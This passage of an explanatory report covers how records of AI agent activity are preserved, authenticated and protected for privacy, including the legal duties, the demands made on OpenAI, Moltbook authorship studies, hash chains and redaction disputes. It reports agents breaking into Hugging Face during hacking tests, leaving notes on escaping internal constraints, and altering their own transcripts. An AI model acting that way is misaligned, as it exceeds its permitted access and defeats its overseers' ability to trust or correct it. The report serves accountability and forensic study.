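A developer could report an incident to California on day 15, let its logs expire on day 30 and still comply with SB 53. Officials would know from the report that something had happened, but the transcripts might be gone by the time they asked for them.

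At the end of September 2026, the White House and the main AI developers agreed on further safety commitments, including independent audits and more internal oversight (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The agreement isn't binding, and OpenAI's head of global affairs said the companies still had to make the commitments more specific. Log retention would be a sensible place to start, because auditors will need old logs to check anything.

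### When a lawsuit is foreseeable

American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. The company must then suspend routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. Destroying or losing evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation.

A well-known example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case in New York. Lawyers for the bank told its staff to keep relevant emails, but some employees deleted them anyway. In 2004 the judge decided to tell the jury that it could assume the missing emails would have hurt the bank's case. The jury awarded Laura Zubulake about $29 million the following year.

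Federal courts have needed more than carelessness to impose such a penalty for lost electronic records since 2015, when a revised Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect. A judge works through these questions:

1. Did the company have a duty to keep the data because it could foresee a lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Can the other side restore the data or get them elsewhere?
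4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, but no more than that.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then can the judge tell the jury to assume the worst, dismiss the case or decide it against the company.

OpenAI's decision in July to reimage the machines its agents had compromised shows how hard it is to justify severe penalties. A lawsuit was foreseeable once the company knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But if reimaging destroyed evidence, OpenAI could say that it was trying to stop the agents rather than hide something. A court might order some remedy, but severe penalties seem unlikely on the known facts.

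Deliberately destroying records carries a much greater legal risk for the people involved. Anyone who knowingly does so to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not begun.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 3 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, 15 Republican state attorneys general sent the company a demand to preserve evidence. The letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), lists eleven classes of material:

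1. the July intrusion into Hugging Face, including other accounts or services that the agents used
2. how OpenAI discovered the intrusion
3. the unreleased model involved
4. OpenAI's internal reviews and public statements
5. cases in which models used exposed passwords or keys on other public services
6. past and present tests of advanced hacking, including ExploitGym
7. earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models or agents
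8. notes that agents left "apparently for future versions of" themselves, and what OpenAI did about them
9. policies and oversight meant to keep tests safe
10. concerns, complaints and recommendations about further safeguards
11. staff who were involved or knew about any of this.

The list is better than most retention rules because it includes the organisation as well as the software. Classes 9 to 11 could show who worried about the tests and who decided to continue. Class 3 covers everything relating "in any way" to the research model, which should include its weights, its checkpoints and the transcripts from its training. OpenAI had already locked the weights away, and deleting them after this letter would be very hard to defend.

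Class 8, the most unusual, comes from a Reuters report that an agent had left instructions on how others could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. The wording of class 8 fits a note meant for a later run better than a message between two agents running at the same time, and many of the messages on OpenAI's package server were of the second kind. Those about Hugging Face fall under class 1 anyway, but a message from May about something else might not fall under any class. OpenAI would be wise to read the request broadly, since keeping the whole message board is easier than sorting it.

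The wiki incident was not yet public, so the letter doesn't mention it. Class 7 might cover it, but only if editing a wiki that anyone can edit counts as unauthorised access.

The attorneys general had not sued OpenAI, and their letter is not a court order. It warns that failure to preserve the material "could result in spoliation sanctions" if a lawsuit follows. Its main legal effect is to make it almost impossible for OpenAI to claim later that it did not anticipate a lawsuit. The letter does not require OpenAI to hand anything over, and it sets no format or end date. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that it ran the tests safely.

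### Congress asks for the logs

A week later, on 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 28 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer 23 groups of questions by 24 August. They also asked for the task prompt, the scoring incentives and either the models' reasoning or a detailed description of it. They asked, too, about notes, code or anything else that an agent had left for later versions to find.

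OpenAI replied on 31 August, according to Casar. It referred the members to its technical report, its Black Hat talk, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, a software company. It did not provide the logs. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) dates the reply to 2 September but agrees that it did not include the logs.

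On 2 September Casar called the reply insufficient. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed several questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and what had happened to the credentials they took. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June without describing it or saying how much there was.

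Publishing every log would have been a bad idea, because the transcripts contain attack methods and stolen credentials, and many would need heavy redaction. But these problems don't justify withholding the task prompt or a count of earlier incidents.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent his own questions on 9 September, with answers due by 24 September. He asked whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted access to the logs for the whole period. He also asked how the design of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched six days earlier, would affect records of what agents do and why. He mentioned "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model repeats some of its internal calculations before it writes the next token. The model may then do more of its reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought, and a law on keeping logs can't preserve that reasoning.

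OpenAI could decline all these requests because individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Democrats were in the minority in both chambers.

### California's subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have that power. His office opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that a court can enforce. Duball reported on 2 October that the subpoena sought more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. Bonta said his office was still determining whether developers should be held legally accountable. A day earlier, news reports had said the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

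Unlike the letter of 3 August, a subpoena requires OpenAI to produce material. But it doesn't make that material public, so outside researchers may have to wait for a lawsuit or a settlement to see any of it.

Investigators can also lose access to people who understand the records. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball cites. One of them confirmed being the company's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. The company still has to keep their relevant messages and files, because class 11 of the letter from the attorneys general covers people who knew about the incident. Investigators may also need to interview them to learn what was never written down.

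### Deleted logs and third parties

These demands cannot restore a log that a company has already deleted. If OpenAI had kept deleting old entries from a 30-day log until the attorneys general's letter arrived, the oldest remaining entries would have dated from 4 July. The log would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' first messages. A company also does not violate any preservation duty if it deletes records on schedule before it has any reason to expect a dispute.

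The letter of 3 August bound only OpenAI. The wikis, the outside storage service and the owners of other affected sites received no such request. An American company that isn't part of a dispute can usually keep deleting its records until somebody serves it with a legal demand. The administrator of DseWiki removed many of the agents' pages in June to clean up spam.

Under the Stored Communications Act, a US government body can require an email, messaging or online storage company to preserve its existing records for 90 days while officials seek a court order, and can renew the request once for another 90 days. The request is quick and doesn't need a judge's approval. But officials have to know which company to ask, and private researchers can't make these requests.

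By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 third parties that its models' "misaligned activity" had affected. A site owner who receives a notice learns that there may be records worth saving, but the notice alone doesn't oblige the owner to save them. Some notices may have arrived after the records were deleted. For example, if agents visited a website on 22 June and its server keeps logs for 90 days, the entries expired on 20 September.

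## How can later readers tell whether a record is genuine?

Later readers have to ask separately who wrote a record, whether it has changed since, and whether it was true when recorded, because evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help with the others. Suppose an investigator finds a Moltbook post from 30 January 2026 in which an agent announces that it has copied itself to another computer. A person may have written the post, somebody may have changed the text afterwards, or the agent may have written exactly these words without having copied anything.

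### Sorting authors by their timing

The text of a Moltbook post is a poor guide to who wrote it, because people can imitate agents or tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts instead. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule called the heartbeat, and according to Li, Moltbook's instructions at the time set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent would post at fairly even intervals if left alone, and at irregular times if a person prompted it.

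The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the score is 1.3. Li counted authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The sample covers 14 days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 authors had the five posts the method requires. The method classified 15.3% of these authors as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between.

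Li then looked up the first author to post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, and found that none was clearly an autonomous agent. Claims of consciousness, a joke religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with authors who posted irregularly. The first anti-human manifesto came from an author in the middle range, but Li attributed this theme to people too, because such posts were seven times rarer after the site had been offline. The phrase "my human" was in Moltbook's instructions to agents, and the evidence on secret languages was mixed.

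Li's most convincing result doesn't depend on the heartbeat. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected up to 5 February, and wrote almost all of them on that day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One operator probably ran all four.

### Problems with the heartbeat test

Li had no posts with known authors and so could not check the classification directly. The main support for it comes from the shutdown after Moltbook's database was exposed. The site reset every agent's credentials, and owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the authors who posted were classified as irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that people had come back first and that the method worked.

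But the shutdown makes an agent look irregular. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. Suppose an agent posts 21 times, every four hours except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. Its score is about 1.45, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though it posted regularly whenever the site was up. Every agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has such a gap, which could explain much of the 87.7%.

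The dates of the outage are also doubtful. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments by the four busy accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. One passage has people returning first, but another has the regular agents resuming "before human operators re-engaged".

An earlier version, dated 7 February, had a smaller sample and more encouraging results. Li classed 26.5% of authors in that sample as autonomous and reported that irregular posters were more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and promotional content. Neither association held in the larger sample. The 36.9% used for comparison also fits the earlier sample much better than the later one, where 54.8% of authors were irregular. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.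 The finding about the four accounts is well supported, but the 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of Moltbook that people controlled.

### Irregular agents and impossible typists

Replying directly to Li in *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) argues that a very regular rhythm is good evidence of automation, but an irregular one is weak evidence of a person. An agent may wake early because somebody mentioned it, retry after hitting a rate limit, or go silent because its owner closed the laptop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents posted irregularly, typically with a few minutes or less between actions, and concluded that these agents were automated. Unlike Li, they counted comments as well as posts, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

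Lewis looked for comments posted faster than a person could type them. An account called eudaemon_0 published two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart. Another, Dominus, published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Dominus may also have started the talk of consciousness, which is Li's first theme. Li traced it to a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Lewis cites a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". If these are the same post, Li counts its author as human-influenced and Lewis counts it as automated.

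Both could be right, since a program can publish what a person asked for. Speed shows only that software submitted the text. The owner's transcript would show whose idea the text was, because it contains the prompt.

Precise timestamps can matter as much as the text. An archive that rounded times to the minute would have lost the 12-second and sub-second gaps, which were the best evidence of automation on the site. An archivist should save the posting time exactly as the site gives it and record the collection time in a separate field.

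Some fakes can be identified without statistics. Fortune (2026) reported on a researcher who checked the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were traced to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. A complete archive would immediately reveal that a post had been made up, but if the archive has gaps, a missing post is only weak evidence of forgery.

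### When anyone could edit Moltbook

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* is the main account of the database exposure. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. A site can safely show its Supabase access key to every visitor if the database has rules about who may read or change each row, but Moltbook's database had no such rules.

Outsiders could edit posts on Moltbook until the site blocked them at 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Wiz had first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January, and by 23:29 the site had secured the table containing the agents' keys. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that posts could still be edited, and tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post. Wiz describes no edits other than its own, but at least one other outsider also found the flaw, and Wiz thinks the exposure casts doubt on all the posts, votes and scores from that period. Only Moltbook's database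 logs, if anybody kept them, could show whether someone else changed anything.

Anyone who copied an agent's exposed key could post as that agent until Moltbook reset the key, so a post may be attributed to the wrong author even if its text was never altered.

Every archive of those days has both problems, however careful its makers were, because a crawler copies what the site serves. Even an archive made in March would still contain an edit from 31 January. The timestamps came from the same database, so the timing evidence for those days is also open to doubt, although a forger would have had little reason to invent thousands of sub-second gaps.

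Comparing copies made at different times can help show whether a record was altered. If two people saved the same text of a post, one on 29 January and the other on 5 February, it is unlikely that anyone changed it in between. The Moltbook datasets overlap in time, so investigators can make such comparisons if they know when each copy was made. Two copies from mid-February would match even if the post had been altered before then. In July 2026 Lewis compared archived posts with the live site and found no changes in the posts checked. This is evidence against alterations in the months after the archive was made, but not in the days before.

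### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash (a short code that changes when the data does) of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do that keeps its log this way. Each row has a number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which is computed from the number, the previous hash and the row's content. A checking program recomputes the hashes from the first row onward and reports the first mismatch.

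Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simplified version. To get each entry's code, we multiply the previous code by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous code.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 12 emails | 0 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| 2 | Deleted 40 emails | 12 | 7 × 12 + 40 = 124, so 24 |
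| 3 | Sent 3 emails | 24 | 7 × 24 + 3 = 171, so 71 |

If somebody changes the second entry to "Deleted 4 emails", the checker computes 7 × 12 + 4 = 88, finds 24 in the log and reports a break at entry 2. If the forger also replaces that 24 with 88, the third entry still has 24 as its previous code, so the checker reports a break at entry 3 instead.

A thorough forger can also recompute the third entry's code, which becomes 19. The chain is then consistent, and nobody who has only the log can detect the change. But anyone who wrote down the original final code, 71, will see that it no longer matches. A hash chain therefore protects a log against tampering by its keeper only if somebody else has a recent code from it.

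The toy version would be easy to cheat, because many different numbers give the same two digits. With SHA-256, the hash function that most of these systems use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

### Merkle trees, timestamps and outside copies

To check one entry in a chain, a reader needs all the entries after it, up to a code that somebody else has kept. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single code, called the root, remains. With eight entries, someone who has the root can check entry 3 with three other codes: the one for entry 4, the one for entries 1 and 2 together, and the one for entries 5 to 8. The proof grows very slowly as the log gets longer. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kilobytes. Browsers already rely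 on public logs of this kind to catch falsely issued website certificates.

To get a trusted timestamp, the log's keeper sends the root to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the log. The signature proves that the log existed by that time, so nobody can write it a month later and backdate it. It does not prove that the logged events happened, or when they happened. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent runs, uses a standard form of trusted timestamp.

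The codes can detect a change but can't restore the original text. Restoring it requires a full copy that the log's keeper cannot alter. Moltbook's archivists provide such copies, and could make them better evidence by publishing a hash of each day's file as they finish it. Later readers could then tell whether an archive had changed since that day, but not whether the site's text was already false when it was collected.

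### What protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested most of these methods together. The system chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries and writes each tree's root to a public blockchain, where neither side in a dispute can alter it.

Researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. A plain hash chain revealed the edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle trees revealed them at all ten. Only Merkle roots recorded on a blockchain revealed a fork, in which the log's keeper shows different histories to different people.

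Recording an event took 512 bytes and a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. For 100,000 events, the blockchain fees would be about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the cheaper rate, protecting the 17,000 or so actions in Hugging Face's attack log would have cost about 40 cents. These fees are projections from assumed prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test cheaper alternatives such as a timestamp service, which would probably be enough for most companies.

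*AuditWeave* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, with chained recording 93 times slower than adding entries to a simple list in memory. Chained recording still handles about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. An agent usually takes far longer to complete a single step than this method takes to record an event, so the slowdown is not a good reason to leave agent logs unprotected.

### A perfect chain around a false entry

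None of this helps if the entry was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record that aider's software keeps, then made the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

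Records can also be wrong without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected them and recorded neither the attempt nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, but the transcripts looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

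Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. In a test using 115 records, each altered in one place, one AI model detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% of the changes.

Researchers detected altered records by keeping a second log outside the framework's control. Their test environment recorded everything that passed between the framework and the model, as well as the processes the agent started. A program then compared the two records, treating anything only in the outside log as an omission and anything only in the framework's record as an invention. In one test, with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers controlled the whole environment,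 so results in an ordinary company would probably be worse.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why the second log is necessary. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, both approved by a person. These may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may also have sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether a person approved every email.

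In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server shows four. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao treats the sender as unknown until another record identifies it. If the record of approvals is complete, one unapproved email would disprove the company's claim that a person approves every email, but supporting that claim requires an independent record of all of them.

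The outside log must be kept in a different place, and the agent must not be able to change it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents altered some entries in their own transcripts. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that once an intruder controls a machine, a log written there can protect only the entries made before the break-in. Useful outside logs often exist already, at the model's provider, the mail server or the website the agent visited. But the two logs are hardly independent if the same administrator password opens both.

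Two logs can both contain an agent's false claim that it deleted a file, so an investigator still has to check whether the file was deleted.

### Custody of a file that keeps changing

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. The procedure is well established for a fixed file such as a model's weights. Investigators hash the file when they receive it, store it where nobody can alter it, and record every transfer. An agent's memory may change an hour after it is hashed, and the hash then no longer matches the live file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping dated snapshots of such material, along with the logs and settings from the same time, but they consider the problem unresolved.

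For the memory file of Ana's agent in the earlier example, an investigator could proceed like this:

1. Pause the agent without restarting it, because a restart can delete OpenClaw's runtime logs.
2. Copy the memory file and any documents it links to, and note the time and how far the laptop's clock is off.
3. Compute a hash of each copy and have an outside service timestamp it.
4. Record who made the copies, from which machine, and who receives them.
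5. Treat every later snapshot as a new piece of evidence, and never overwrite an old one.

This procedure protects the copy from the moment someone makes it, but it does not show what the file contained before then, when Ana or the agent could have changed it.

Comparing snapshots with the transcript can fill in part of that history. Suppose a snapshot from 1 June has 20 lines and one from 14 June has 23, but the transcript records two additions and no deletions between those dates. The transcript doesn't account for one line. Ana may have typed it, another program may have added it, or the transcript may be missing an entry.

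## How can records be kept without exposing private data?

An exact copy of an agent's memory file is the best evidence of what the agent retained over time. It also contains every private detail the agent noted about its owner and the owner's friends, so whoever keeps the copy has to decide who may read it and what to remove first. Public posts raise the same problem, because agents sometimes publish things their owners would want to keep secret.

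### Passwords in public posts

Brach and colleagues searched all 2,663,967 titles, posts and comments in their copy of Moltbook's first 12 days. They used Presidio, a free Microsoft program that recognises email addresses, phone numbers, bank details and similar data by their form, and added three patterns of their own. The first looked for access keys in the form OpenAI uses, "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 characters. The second looked for passwords by matching whatever followed the word "password" or a common abbreviation of it. The third looked for recovery phrases, which let anyone who has them empty a cryptocurrency wallet, by matching at least 12 consecutive words from the standard list that wallets use.

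| What the search matched | Matches |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency addresses | 7,203 |
| Phone numbers | 3,240 |
| Email addresses | 2,176 |
| US social security and taxpayer numbers | 555 |
| Passwords | 140 |
| Access keys | 48 |
| Wallet recovery phrases | 7 |
| Bank card and account numbers | 4 |

Only 0.47% of the texts contained a match, and many matches are probably harmless. People publish cryptocurrency addresses to receive money, and a nine-digit number may not be a social security number. The search would also have missed any access key that doesn't start with "sk-". The paper describes the search as removing names, but none of its listed search categories covers people's names. A post in which an agent gives its human's full name and says they start chemotherapy on Tuesday would have passed through unchanged.

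Brach and colleagues replaced each match with a label for its type but kept the post's number. Gautam and colleagues keep posts from the same weeks in their original form. The two archives are easy to match by post number, and *Interaction Theater* (2026) has already merged three public Moltbook archives this way. A thief could use the labels in the masked archive to find which posts to look up in the unmasked one. Reporting an exposed access key to the company that issued it, which can cancel it, is safer than relying on masking.

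People can ask Brach and colleagues to remove material from the dataset. The team promises to act within 30 days and apply the change to the next version, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

### Do agent posts involve human subjects?

People could post on Moltbook by typing the agents' commands, and agents posted phone numbers and email addresses, at least some of which belonged to real people. This evidence does not fit well with two published descriptions of the Moltbook archive. Gautam and colleagues, who collected it, state that agents wrote everything in it and that the collection therefore involves no human subjects and needed no ethics board approval. Manik and Wang (2026), who studied an early part of the archive in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, wrote that it contains no personal data.

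Gautam and colleagues argue more convincingly that anyone could already read these posts and that researchers routinely archive public social media. But researchers who archive social media are studying people, so the comparison counts against the claim that no human subjects are involved. Ethics boards often exempt research on public posts and might well have exempted this archive, but asking one would still have made somebody consider the agents' owners.

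The team acknowledges that owners may not have expected or agreed to the archiving. An owner who lets an agent post in public has accepted that strangers will read the posts, but perhaps not that strangers will keep them permanently. If the agent includes a colleague's phone number in a post, the colleague hasn't agreed to either. Researchers can't ask such people for consent in advance because identifying them requires collecting and searching the text first.

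Gautam and colleagues are withholding one table, the record of which agents follow which, until they have assessed the risk of releasing it. If one person sets up 30 agents that all follow one another, the group stands out in the graph and may point to that person. The team did publish each agent's number of followers.

That caution protects less than it seems to, because the archive's published list of columns includes one for the X account of each agent's owner. Where that column is filled in, readers can look up what they could only have inferred from the graph. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) also reports owner data for every agent profile it collected, and *MoltNet* (2026) stores details of the owners' X accounts with the profiles of 149,574 agents. Owner data helps establish whether accounts are independent, but most people who download these datasets don't need the actual names.

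### What European privacy law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers information about any identifiable living person, even if an agent wrote it and even if it is already public. It applies to both archive teams, which work at European institutions. (Norway, where Gautam and colleagues are based, is outside the EU but has adopted the GDPR.)

Several of the GDPR's rules conflict with long retention. Data minimisation means an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right, in many situations, to have their data erased. The usual argument for keeping agent records that look unimportant is that they might be useful one day, but data minimisation rules out that sort of purpose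 for personal data.

Under the GDPR, an archive kept in the public interest or for scientific or historical research may keep personal data for longer than usual. It may also refuse to erase the data if erasure would make the archive's purpose impossible to achieve or seriously impair it. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. If data that identifies nobody would serve the purpose equally well, the archive must use that instead.

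Public-interest archiving is a narrow category under the GDPR, whose preamble describes bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records, such as national archives. A university team would more likely rely on the research exception, and an AI company that kept its customers' transcripts for future historians would have trouble relying on either. Companies have firmer grounds for keeping some records, since the GDPR lets them keep what another law requires or what they need for a legal claim. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal use, so Ana can keep her own agent's transcripts as long as she likes.

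An archive can meet most requests for erasure and still preserve the historical record. If someone finds their phone number in an archived post, the archive can mask the number and keep the rest. The decision is harder when an agent's owner wants to erase the post that started an incident. The archive would have a good argument for refusing, at least while people are still investigating.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

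In May 2025 an American magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These logs were a very large set of private records and included chats that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a lawsuit that The New York Times had filed in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other publishers had joined in.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and developers using the API without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers.

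OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad, rested on speculation and forced it to break its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. According to Dataconomy, it also objected that the order would require engineering work and conflict with the GDPR. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections in June, partly because OpenAI had told users in its terms that it might keep their data for legal reasons. Nearly all of the chats had nothing to do with the newspapers, as OpenAI said, but neither side could tell in advance which deleted chats mattered, and the publishers could not have examined them later if they had not been kept.

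On 9 October the court ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs, effective 26 September. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that this requirement did not cover data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Whether users' deleted chats were kept therefore depended on where they lived.

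In an update later that month, OpenAI wrote that it was holding limited data from April to September 2025 in a separate system. Only a small legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. Because the order covered the ordinary API, the data probably includes requests from many early agents, but researchers who study agents have no right to see it.

### Twenty million redacted chats

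The publishers also wanted to read chats that users had not deleted. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), and the dispute eventually centered on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted and temporary chats, so it was separate from the data saved under the preservation order.

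OpenAI offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles, or to provide general statistics on how people had used ChatGPT. The publishers refused both, and in November 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over the whole sample. She reasoned that even chats without news content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Similarly, investigators trying to find out whether a certain message made agents misbehave would also need to look at agents that read the message and behaved well.

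Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Wang: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the publishers could use the chats. Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

Ten days later, Wang found that OpenAI had removed far too much. She called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The publishers alleged that billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and journalists, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces sanctions fight over ChatGPT logs*. Two billion redactions would average 100 per chat. A program that hides names will also hide reporters' bylines, which are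 among the first things to search for in a case about copied journalism.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argued that nobody could hand over chats "in whole" and also thoroughly remove the identifying details. That is largely true of free text, since the details that identify a person are often part of what they are discussing. The court's third safeguard, which limits who may read the chats, therefore matters more, because it still works when the redaction program misses something.

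In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of continuing to delete logs after the preservation order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI rejected the accusations and said that it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). The broader case was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

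### Six ways to limit exposure

Some remedies remove information from a record, while others leave it complete and restrict who can read it.

| Remedy | What it protects | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Details that somebody recognises as private | Names and links that were themselves the evidence |
| Pseudonyms (codes instead of names) | The identity of accounts and owners | Links to other datasets, and sometimes links between accounts |
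| Aggregate statistics | The text, and most individuals | Who did what, and in which order |
| Encryption with split keys | Everything, until enough key holders agree | Nothing, unless the holders lose too many keys |
| Delayed opening | Everything, until a set date | The chance to act on the records before then |
| Supervised reading room | The text, from copying and leaks | Their own tools, and some of their independence |

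Aggregate statistics are the least useful for finding how a failure started. A chart of daily posts can show that an instruction spread on 9 February, but not which agent acted on it first. Statistics can also reveal private information. If a forum reports that three members of a small group mentioned bankruptcy on Monday and four on Tuesday, and only Ana joined in between, everybody in the group can guess who the fourth was. Sidhu and colleagues warn that neither pseudonyms nor aggregation fully protects people, because researchers have found ways to undo both.

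Splitting a key lets several organisations guard a record so that none of them can open it alone. Suppose the key is 7. Somebody picks a second secret number, 3, and adds it to the key once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third, so the holders get 10, 13 and 16. The first two holders can compare their numbers, see that the step is 3, and subtract it from 10 to get 7. The first holder alone has only 10, which would also fit a key of 4 and a step of 6. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one holder's number gives no information about the key.

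This protects against one dishonest or careless holder. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share over ten years, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three lose theirs is about 0.7%, compared with a 5% chance of losing a record kept by a single holder. OpenAI has planned stricter encryption for ChatGPT that would prevent even the company from reading users' messages. That would be excellent for privacy, but investigators could then get the messages only from users.

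How long to seal a record depends on what is in it. An access key becomes harmless once its issuer cancels it, so a delay of a few months may be enough, but a social security number or a medical history stays sensitive for a lifetime. However, a long seal defeats the purpose of an incident investigation. If the wikis had sealed their edit histories for five years, outsiders would not have learned of the agents' messages until 2031. A sealed archive of agent transcripts would therefore need a rule for opening part of it early after a serious incident.

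The publishers' lawsuit has also tested a reading room. In September 2024 the court approved what it called "a very, very tightly controlled environment" for inspecting OpenAI's training data, a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI provided. The publishers' lawyers complain of dozens of emails and calls and many flights across the country. They also accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it had no efficient way to search the data when OpenAI had already run such searches. Another dispute arose after a change to one of the machines wiped the folder structure from a drive where the Times kept its search results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for the change and was using a temporary drive incorrectly, and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

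A reading room protects people's data fairly well, but visitors depend on its host. They should at least be able to bring their own search programs, save their work where the host can't erase it, and take out their findings after a privacy check. Legal protections for cockpit recordings have a similar aim.

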